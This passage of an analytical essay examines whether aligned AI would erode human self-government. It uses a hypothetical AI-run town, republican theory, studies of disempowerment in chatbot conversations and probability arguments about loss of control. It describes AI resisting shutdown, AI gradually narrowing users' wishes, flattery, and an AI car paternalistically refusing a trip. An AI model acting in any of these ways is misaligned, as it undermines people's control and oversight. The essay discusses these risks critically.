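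By this standard the residents have lost their autonomy in public life, though they still choose their own jobs and friends. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because in an ordinary town of 10,000 a council of perhaps nine people makes these decisions, and most other residents vote every few years without reading the budget. The AI has replaced the daily judgement of those nine people and the occasional judgement of everyone else. The residents have also lost the chance to join the council and much of their reason to argue about what it should do.

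Those arguments sometimes create the wishes the AI is supposed to follow. The pool might have the support of 52 percent of residents before anyone discusses the matter, and the library might have 55 percent after a month of debate. Both results are what the residents "would have wished", so the AI needs a rule for choosing between the wishes people have and the wishes they would form. It also has to decide how long the imaginary debate lasts and who speaks first. If the residents choose the rule, they have used their own judgement on the most important question. If the AI chooses it, the AI is doing some of the governing, however faithfully it follows the result.

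### Not living at another's mercy

Pettit's own theory, which he calls republican after the Roman republic, defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". Berlin compared a free choice to a corridor in which every door is open, including the doors a person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any door at will, so a person who walks through one does so only because the doorkeeper allows it.

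The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that if freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave who learned to keep his master in a good mood would become freer. Republicans find this absurd. In their view, the slave would become freer if a law limited the master's power, but not if either of them simply behaved better toward the other.

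Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligent AI and concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." He argues that even an AI that asks people what they want and then does it would dominate them, because citizens' final check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and a superintelligence could defeat any attempt. In his view, a promise that the AI will never want to harm people doesn't help, since it could still harm them if it wanted to. The AI would have to be incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow doubts that engineers could build such a machine, or that it would count as an agent.

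His doubt about agency may help the residents. Domination in Pettit's sense requires another agent with a will of its own. If the town's AI has no will beyond carrying out the residents' will, it is hard to say who dominates them. The best candidate would be the person with the password for changing the AI's instructions.

People can also give away power without acquiring a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he answers to her for how he uses the key. The town's AI is like Bob if the residents could take their powers back. If it runs the police, the water and the electricity, and nobody else could, then the residents have a master, even if a kind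 one. The AI might make equally good decisions in either case, so someone would have to find out what would happen if the residents tried to take over.

Critics say that non-domination is just an obscure name for security against interference. This dispute matters most under perfect alignment, which reduces the chance of unwelcome interference to zero. If the critics are right, people living under such an AI are completely secure and have lost nothing. Republican theorists reply that the aim is to make people less subject to a master, and that giving them a better master doesn't achieve this.

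Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good God. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life and nobody could overthrow it, so by the same reasoning nobody should want one to exist. Luck suggests that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with a power that interferes only when it is right to. He imagines that luxury provided by AI corrupts humanity, which then decides to destroy every rival civilisation in the galaxy. An AI that could act against human wishes would stop the attack, and Luck thinks that future is clearly better. He is probably right, but he accepts that the people in it are less free, so his argument is about how much freedom is worth. The AI in his example also overrules people, which the town's AI never does.

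Philosophers still dispute the theory. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) replies to Niko Kolodny, who sympathises with much of republican thought but challenges the role it gives to non-domination in deciding what a state owes its citizens.

Small changes to the town can change the verdict on one account while leaving another alone:

| Version of the town | Do residents get what they want? | Can they change the outcome? | Do they use their own judgement? | Are they free of a master? |
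|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can overrule the AI but never do | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if they could run the town without it |
| The AI makes the same decisions and they cannot overrule it | Yes | Only by changing their minds | No | No |
| The AI changes their wishes, then grants them | Yes | In form only | No | No |
| They debate and vote, and the AI carries out the result | Less often | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they could dismiss it |

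### When people wish their judgement away

In the thirty-first year, the residents notice that their right to overrule the AI doorkeeper takes up an evening of meetings every month and has never changed anything, so they ask to abolish that right. An AI aligned to their present wishes will do so, and the residents will then be unable to dismiss the AI.

The AI could refuse in order to protect their autonomy, but it would then be overriding adults for their own good, which is paternalism. As Luck notes, Pettit counts paternalism as a clear case of domination, because the paternalist acts on his own view of other people's interests and treats their view as inferior. Berlin also worried about rulers who claim that their victims' "real" selves have consented. An AI would be making the same claim if it kept the monthly meetings going against everyone's stated wishes on the grounds that deep down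 they valued self-government.

John Stuart Mill argued that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting him choose. An AI that followed Mill might grant people every wish except a wish to give up power permanently. This would still be paternalism, but it would interfere with only one decision.

The example of Bob's key suggests a way to avoid even that. The residents could agree in advance that abolishing their veto takes two votes, ten years apart. If the AI refuses to abolish the veto after one vote, it is enforcing their own decision, which they can still reverse. This works only if they adopt the rule while they still care about it. Their children will never have agreed to it, but the same is true of national constitutions, and few people think that makes them illegitimate.

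### Krook's argument about lost skills

Krook thinks people would face a catch-22 in which they either decide for themselves and get worse results or obey AI and get better ones. His example is driving. An analysis of insurance claims found that Waymo's self-driving cars led to 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. If the difference is that large, insisting on driving yourself seems selfish. But Krook also imagines a car that refuses to take its passenger to a best friend's birthday party because it is raining and the roads are dangerous.

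Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's life. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years in one under her father, and told a judge in 2021, "I just want my life back." The comparison fits an AI that serves people's interests whether or not they agree, and Krook describes his AI as acting in humanity's best interests. But an AI aligned to people's wishes would have released Spears the day she asked. Her case illustrates the danger of paternalism, and is less relevant to a town whose residents are content.

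Krook's argument about contented people assumes that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy. He supports this with the "happy slave" of pro-slavery propaganda, and cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Douglass's remark shows that slaveholders were wrong to take singing as a sign of happiness, but it is not evidence about people who really are happy. Another of his remarks, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports Krook better: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". Even so, the residents' position differs from slavery because they can vote to dismiss the AI.

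Krook's strongest point is that this ability may not last. He compares skills to muscles, which waste away without use. Each good decision the AI makes gives the town's residents less reason to practise governing, and nobody there has drawn up a budget or chaired a planning meeting for thirty years. The residents can still reject the AI's plan, but none of them could write another. Their legal right to overrule the AI has not changed since the council retired, but it is worth much less.

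The evidence that AI causes this is still thin. Krook cites a survey in which Microsoft researchers asked 319 knowledge workers about a total of 936 occasions when they had used AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. But the survey relied on people's own reports of their effort, and a single survey cannot show that anyone's ability declined.

Losing some skills also does no harm. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants, gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Losing the ability to tell whether a town is well run is more worrying, because the right to overrule the AI is useless without it. The residents could stay in practice by running the town themselves for one year in every ten. A perfectly aligned AI would help them do this, but only if they wanted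 to.

### How an aligned AI could narrow people's wishes

Alignment research often treats human intentions as fixed, so that the AI's only task is to discover and follow them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI also changes what people intend. Because simple intentions are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, an AI that tries only to satisfy intentions will tend to simplify them, even if it never seeks power or deceives anyone. Psychologists have found that people can be wrong about whether they are in control, so they could approve of every step without noticing that they are losing control.

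They illustrate this with a simulation of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. When only random events change how much the person values each option, all four stay in use over 10,000 choices. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever option it predicts the person will value most. Each recommendation raises the person's valuation of that option by an amount 1/200 the size of the random influences. By the end, the person almost always chooses the same option.

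Such a small nudge can matter because it always pushes in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, up or down, the total is typically about 100 away from where it started. The same number of nudges of 0.005 adds up to 50. After 40,000 steps the two effects are equal, and from then on the nudges have the larger effect. In the simulation the nudges overtake the random changes sooner, because an option that gains value is more likely to be recommended again.

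In the town, the four options might be uses for an empty field: a park, a market, allotments or a football pitch. The residents like them equally, but the AI mentions football slightly more often. A generation later, nobody thinks of using a field for anything but football, and, as the residents wish, every field becomes a football pitch.

The simulation shows only that this can happen, because the researchers assumed that recommendations raise an option's value, and real people get bored. The simulated person also collected more reward with the AI than without it, so the AI did no harm if autonomy means getting what one wants. The more serious problem is that several different futures count as perfectly aligned if the AI's own behaviour affects what people want. The AI could lead the residents to want a pool and then build one, or do the same with a library. Following their wishes does not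 determine which wishes it should produce, and an AI that talks to people at all will influence them.

Mitelut and colleagues propose giving AI a separate goal of preserving agency. They measure a person's freedom, F, by adding up the value of all the goals open to that person:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)

Here f(g) depends on how much a goal contributes to the person's well-being and whether the person could achieve it. If the four uses of the field are worth 10 each, F is 40. Under a plain sum, an AI that raised football to 45 and eliminated the other three uses would seem to have increased freedom, so the researchers penalize any goal that loses value. As written, their formula multiplies the penalty by whatever value the goal has left, so a goal that disappears adds nothing to the penalty. Subtracting an amount for each loss would do what they intend. If each point lost took one point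 off the total, the all-football town would score 45 − 30 = 15.

A goal of this kind brings back the charge of paternalism. They want the penalty to be able to outweigh any economic gain, so the AI would keep the allotments open even if every resident wanted them gone. They admit that calculating everyone's future agency may be impossible, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a rough substitute. A short list of rights would at least limit how often the AI overrode anyone.

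### The case for handing over

People already delegate to doctors and central bankers without giving up self-government, because they can change the arrangement. Republican political theorists can accept this too, as long as officials answer for how they use their power. But the residents have handed everything to one system, and unless they keep practicing how to govern, no one will be able to take over from it.

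Tom Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do better on every count, which would give people more effective control of their situation. He writes that refusing to hand over decisions "could be a grave mistake". He cares whether decisions are good for people or are what they would have wanted, and sees no need for people to make the decisions themselves.

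The town shows what he means by effective control. Perhaps the old council promised flood defences for twenty years and never built them. The residents used their own judgement and voted in elections, but their homes still flooded. With the AI they have the defences they always wanted, and it would be strange to tell them that they had more power over their lives before.

Davidson compares letting humans make decisions in a world of superhuman AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The gap in ability may well be that large. But parents keep decisions from a ten-year-old partly so that the child will grow up able to make them, and they hand over more decisions each year. Nobody expects people living under superhuman AI to develop in the same way. If the AI treated them as good parents treat children, it would be preparing them to need it less.

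AI could also help people take part in government. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned AI could represent people in public deliberations that they lack the capacity to handle themselves. This would make participation easier and narrow the gap between what people want and what becomes law. For example, each resident might have an AI that reads the planning documents, argues for that resident's views and reports back. How much residents still used their own judgement would depend on whether they read the reports. The paper does not recommend that AI completely replace human participation, even if the AI is robustly aligned.

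### If people value autonomy, would aligned AI protect it?

The simplest defence of alignment is that people value governing themselves, so an AI perfectly aligned with their values would protect their self-government. Mitelut and colleagues expect this reply and reject it because they think agency has to be a separate and primary goal. They add that most safety research relies on human approval, which is a poor safeguard if people don't notice they are losing agency.

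The reply is partly right. Perfect alignment does not force people to lose their autonomy against their will. If the residents want to run their own schools, the AI can let them and accept a worse timetable. Perfect alignment is even compatible with freedom from a master, if the AI gives up its powers so completely that it could not take them back.

But part of the reply is true only by definition. If "aligned" means "gives people everything they care about, including autonomy", then aligned AI must preserve autonomy, but this doesn't help an engineer decide what to build. The difficult questions are now about what the definition requires. For instance, 60 percent of the residents may want to govern the town themselves while 40 percent would rather stay at home. They cannot all have their way, and if an AI settles the matter for them, it has decided how the town is governed.

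People also want things that conflict. The same resident may value self-government on reflection but skip every meeting. An AI aligned to her requests would let the meetings stop, while one aligned to her reflective values would have to make her life less convenient than she asks it to be. Self-government is unusual because people have it only if they do some of the work. An AI can offer residents the chance to take part, but it cannot provide self-government to those who would rather not.

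The reply therefore answers the fear that aligned AI would take autonomy from people who want to keep it, but it doesn't cover the case in which people give it up willingly. Whether giving it up willingly is a loss depends on which account of autonomy is right.

### What conversations with AI show

The best large-scale evidence on whether people hand their judgement to AI comes from *Who's in Charge?*. Researchers at Anthropic published it in January 2026 with two outside researchers who had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using a tool that protects users' privacy. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

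The ratings covered three dangers: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would hand over moral judgements to the AI, and that the user would hand over important personal actions to it. In some conversations, the AI wrote a user's romantic messages word for word, with emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

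Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those on software development.

Most of these figures measure potential harm, because researchers who see a single conversation rarely learn what the user did next. They found signs of actual harm to users' beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent a message the AI wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets. At 100 million conversations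 a day, the measured rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 cases.

A separate set of conversations, which users had chosen to rate, is more relevant to the dilemma about wishes. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies that train AI on such ratings could end up rewarding it for taking over people's judgement. The researchers think the high ratings may reflect the weakness of short-term ratings, or a real human desire to defer. They also found that the share of risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not say why, though the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

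The study covers only one company's product, its main sample comes from a single week, and the company's own models rated the conversations. Those models are now a year old. The AI in these conversations was also far from perfectly aligned, since it often did harm by flattering people and confirming their delusions. Better alignment would presumably prevent much of that.

The study shows even less about whole societies. A country could have thousands of people who let AI write their love letters and still have a vigorous parliament. A society could also stop governing itself without any of its members being disempowered by the study's definition. The town's residents have accurate beliefs, and the AI's decisions match their values, so researchers using the study's method would find nothing wrong even after thirty years in which only the AI had governed. To detect that kind of loss, they would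 have to study institutions. They could count how often a council changes the AI's proposals, or switch the system off for a month and see who still knows how to run the town.

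## From strong pressure to inevitability

According to step 6 of the state-conflict argument, human disempowerment is inevitable. Writers on AI use that word, and others like it, for three different claims:

- Disempowerment will happen whatever anyone does.
- Disempowerment will happen unless states coordinate to prevent it.
- Disempowerment is likely.

Strong pressure on governments is evidence that disempowerment is likely, or that it will follow if states don't coordinate, but it doesn't show that every attempt to resist the pressure would fail. Negotiating a treaty is a waste of time if nothing can prevent disempowerment, but it may be the most useful thing a government could work on if only coordination can.

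### Who claims what

In *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction* (2025), A. Nobody makes the most explicit claim that nothing can be done. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can reason about as wide a range of problems as a human can. A. Nobody calls humanity's loss of control "the deterministic unfolding of cause and effect", and argues that companies that drop safety limits outcompete those that keep them. A. Nobody also argues that a universal ban is "impossible" because governments will develop AGI in secret.

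The same essay describes a worldwide moratorium, enforced by all governments, as the only real solution, but "highly unlikely". If a moratorium would work, though, the outcome depends on whether governments impose one, even if they are very unlikely to.

A. Nobody also assumes that AGI will rewrite its own goals and resist being switched off. On this view, even a benevolent AGI would have to kill or control people, because people would fear it and try to destroy it. But an AI that puts its own survival above people's lives is not benevolent. The argument is therefore the familiar one about misaligned AI, and it gives no reason to think humans must lose control to AI that does what they tell it.

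Kulveit and colleagues make a weaker claim. They write that gradual disempowerment "could" become effectively irreversible, and that people can still intervene. Their most forceful prediction is that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their place to those who don't. Like Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition, this prediction applies if the competition continues, and they list international coordination among the remedies. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Wiblin overstates the paper's claim when he says, in the introduction to his interview with Duvenaud, that AI able to do all human work "inevitably leads to" disempowerment. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, says in its own profile of the problem that it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

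### Whether a persistent risk must eventually strike

A small risk that never goes away could also make disempowerment inevitable. Suppose each year brings a 2 percent chance of a crisis in which the great powers hand over control for good. The chance of avoiding such a crisis for a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the chance of disempowerment is about 87 percent. After three centuries it is over 99 percent. With a smaller yearly risk, it would take longer to reach the same probability.

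Hellman's 1980s essay *Nuclear War* made this argument about nuclear deterrence. He compared deterrence to playing Russian roulette every day with a 600-chambered revolver. The player has only about a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month, but is almost certain to die if the game goes on long enough. Hellman called nuclear war "virtually inevitable" over a century, and thought that halving the number of weapons would not change that. Yet he wanted governments to stop threatening force and fighting small wars, and stopping would be pointless if nuclear war were coming anyway.

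The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". He was wrong, though the world may have just been lucky. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) identifies a deeper problem, that such arguments treat political crises as independent events, like coin tosses. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had raised the risk in 1962. A near miss with military AI might also make governments more careful. But it might make them less careful, since the US military responded to the Minab school strike by using more AI.

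If the yearly risk starts at 2 percent and halves every decade, the chance that the disaster ever happens is only about 33 percent. Ten years at 2 percent, ten at 1 percent, ten at half a percent and so on add up to 40 percentage points, but the overall chance is lower because the disaster can happen only once. The Strategist quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and falls by a fifth every year, the risk for all time is 5 percent.

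A falling risk can still be enough for inevitability if it falls too slowly. Suppose it takes 50 years to halve from 2 percent to 1 percent, another 100 years to halve again, and 200 years after that. A yearly risk of 1/(n + 49) in year n follows this pattern, and the chance of escaping for N years is then

49/(N + 49)

The chance of escaping disaster is about 33 percent after a century and 5 percent after a thousand years, and it keeps falling towards zero. In general, as long as no single year makes disaster certain, the chance of escaping forever is zero only if the yearly risks add up without limit.

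Nobody knows whether the risk of disempowerment will rise or fall. As AI improves, states have more reason to delegate to it, which raises the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which the danger of extinction rises as AI drives economic growth, though this is an assumption of the model and not a finding. Better alignment and better agreements would lower the risk of disempowerment.

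People may also be unsure whether there is any risk at all. Suppose there is an even chance that the yearly risk is 4 percent and an even chance that it is zero, because AI alone never does better than AI with a human. The average risk in the first year is 2 percent, as before, but the chance of disempowerment over a century is now about 49 percent instead of 87, and it can never rise above 50. Doubt about the premises of the state-conflict argument therefore limits the probability of its conclusion over any period.

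Some risks don't accumulate with time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes a "state risk", such as the danger of an asteroid strike, which builds up for as long as people are exposed to it, from a "step risk", which comes from a single event such as the creation of the first superintelligence. If handing power to AI is mostly a step risk, a 30 percent chance of losing control leaves a 70 percent chance that people keep control and never face that risk again.

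In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models both state risk and step risk for a leading AI company. Delay alone can make things worse, because it adds months of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. Delay helps if the company uses the time for safety research, which makes every later model less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control. A company that does safety research first, and then follows the same development path up to a year late, can reduce this to 8 percent, but its customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

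The 75 percent comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals that gives the number only as an example. The 8 percent also depends on safety research being productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. The scenario is about misaligned AI, so it shows how policy could change the risk of losing control, but not how large the risk from willing delegation is.

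### Whether people could regain control

Anyone who argues that a persistent risk must eventually strike should accept that a persistent chance of recovery must eventually succeed. Suppose people lose control at a rate of 2 percent a year and, once they have lost it, regain it at 8 percent a year. Each period of control lasts 50 years on average and each loss lasts 12.5. In the long run, control is absent for this share of the time:

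loss rate / (loss rate + recovery rate) = 2/(2 + 8) = 20 percent

At an annual recovery rate of 1 percent, human control is absent two-thirds of the time, and at 0.1 percent it is absent about 95 percent of the time. If the recovery rate is constant, only a rate of zero makes the loss permanent, but at 0.1 percent the average loss still lasts a thousand years.

The rate may not be constant, though. If the chance of recovery is 8 percent in the first year and falls by a fifth each year after that, people have only about a one-in-three chance of ever regaining control. Premise 5, that humans cannot reverse the change, therefore requires a reason to think recovery would be impossible from the start or quickly become so.

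Dependence on AI could turn strong pressure into inevitability. 80,000 Hours imagines a company whose share price collapses after its board overrules its AI, and officials who no longer understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them. Such dependence makes it hard to regain control, but a board can still accept a lower share price. Dependence is closer to permanent when switching off the AI would cut off food or water for millions of people.

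Lost skills are a weaker reason. A country with no engineers who can run the power grid could train some, and AI that does what people ask would teach them. Training might take many years, so the country would need a way to keep the power on in the meantime. It would also need enough people who wanted to learn.

Automated coercion is the most serious possibility. Kulveit and colleagues point out that past regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but a government with AI police and soldiers might survive without meeting them. Aligned AI police and soldiers would still obey somebody. All humans would permanently lose control only if the AI stopped obeying people or kept enforcing instructions that no living person could change. The second could happen if a dictator ordered the AI to preserve the regime forever and then died.

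The danger might come long after humans lose control. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people could live in luxury for many years while the machine economy grew around them. Eventually land or energy would become scarce. A family's acre might then look like a criminal waste of resources that could support millions of digital minds, and the family would have little power to defend it. On this account, people would have time to reverse the change but little reason to do so while life was good.

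In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that armed forces will become irreversibly reliant on AI. When he commanded a US Army company, he was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it. He also notes that some army units still rode horses in the 1940s, and that the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Steckler is disputing scenarios in which rogue AI takes over, but slow procurement would also slow voluntary delegation to AI. A long war could speed up procurement, since Ukraine and Russia have adopted new drones much faster than peacetime armies do.

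### What could end the competition

The pressure to delegate decisions to AI would fall if one state became so strong that it had no rival to fear, because it could wait for humans to make decisions. However, most people live in other countries and would lose much of their influence over their own future. The dominant state's citizens might lose theirs too if their government no longer needed them.

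People would lose much less power under a lasting agreement. In AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Citizens who could vote out their government before such an agreement could still do so afterwards, though people in smaller countries might have no say in the terms. An agreement with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year would probably fail within a century, but governments can repair or replace it.

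A halt to development would remove the source of the pressure, if states could enforce it. The writer A. Nobody thinks they couldn't, because someone could develop AGI in a basement "with enough computing power". That condition is demanding, and the website Keep the Future Human argues that computing power is much easier to control than software. It proposes a hard limit on how much computing power can go into a neural network. Inspectors would need access to large data centres everywhere, which would give some power to whoever employed them. Ordinary people would lose little freedom directly, since they don't own large data centres, but they would give up whatever benefits more advanced AI might have brought. If later generations could never lift the halt, they would also lose part of their self-government.

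A halt would also limit how much firms and ministries could delegate to AI, but a dominant state or an arms agreement might leave them free to keep delegating.

### Whether the belief could make itself true

Governments that believe a race is unavoidable may start one they could have avoided, but this depends on which game they are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, delegating is the better choice for a government whatever its rival does, so its beliefs about the rival don't affect that decision. Those beliefs can still discourage it from working on inspections that would change the game.

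In the trust dilemma, beliefs decide the outcome. In the earlier example, each state loses 50 if both hold back and 65 if both delegate, while a lone delegator loses 55 and its rival 75. Let x be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the cheaper choice if

50x + 75(1 − x) < 55x + 65(1 − x)

which is true when x is greater than two-thirds. If each government sees only a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back, both delegate and lose 65 instead of 50. Each will then think that the other's decision proves it was right. With the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use for superintelligence, a state should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that its rival will. Only near certainty about the race would then justify joining it, and that is what a believer in inevitability has.

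Expectations about AI can also be self-fulfilling in the labour market. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to replace. Fewer people then have those skills, so employers have more reason to use AI, even if the original forecast was too early.

The philosopher David Thorstad has a more respectable reason for thinking that restraint might achieve little. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that high existential risk often makes reducing that risk less valuable, contrary to what most people assume. If the risk is a constant 2 percent a year, people will keep control for another 50 years on average. Eliminating the risk for one year adds only one year, because the same risk then returns, while permanently halving it adds 50.

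This supports lasting measures over short pauses, but a short pause can be very valuable if the danger is temporary. On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Thorstad describes the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a low level. He thinks it is probably false for existential risk in general. The hypothesis is more plausible for a step risk, such as the first handover of power to AI, than for a rivalry between states that could revive in any century.

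Belief in danger can also make people safer, as it may have done after the Cuban missile crisis. But a warning of disaster gives governments a reason to act only if it presents the disaster as avoidable. Nobody has measured how many officials believe that disempowerment is inevitable, or shown that the belief has changed a government's decision.

### What the published probabilities refer to

Published probabilities of disaster from AI range from 5 percent to 80 percent, partly because they refer to different events:

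- Duvenaud's 70 to 80 percent is for the loss by 2100 of almost everything he values. As he told Wiblin, that includes a future in which more competitive beings have replaced most of humanity, even if they are fairly interesting. If he counted such a future as good, his figure would be only 5 or 10 percent. It would then refer to a stable dominant power with mostly the wrong values.
- The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 of an "additional 50% chance" that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of these cases.
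- The AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 percent is for an irreversible AI takeover while companies go at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top experts at almost everything. With independent assessors enforcing limits on risk, the figure falls to around 40 percent. Both numbers assume that companies can build such AI.
- According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median answer was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. One version of the question produced a median of 10 percent.
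- The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about one in ten. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* complains that he doesn't explain exactly which failures this covers.
- In mid-2026 the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 70 percent. One bad accident would be enough, and humans could still be fully in control afterwards.

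Davidson guesses, very roughly, that all humans losing control to AI that does what they want is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is closer to the question than the estimates above, none of which is the probability of that outcome. Even Duvenaud gives at least a 20 percent chance of avoiding a much broader range of disasters.

Estimating the chance of step 6 requires combining the chances of the premises. If each of the five had a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only 59 percent. Steckler similarly argues that a military takeover by AI would need many unlikely events to happen together. But disempowerment can be more likely than any single route to it suggests, because there are several routes. Eight independent routes with a 10 percent chance each would give a 57 percent chance that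 at least one occurs. The real routes are not independent, because many of them depend on the same rivalries and the same technology. A durable agreement between the United States and China could make several of them less likely at once, and a war between the two could make several more likely.
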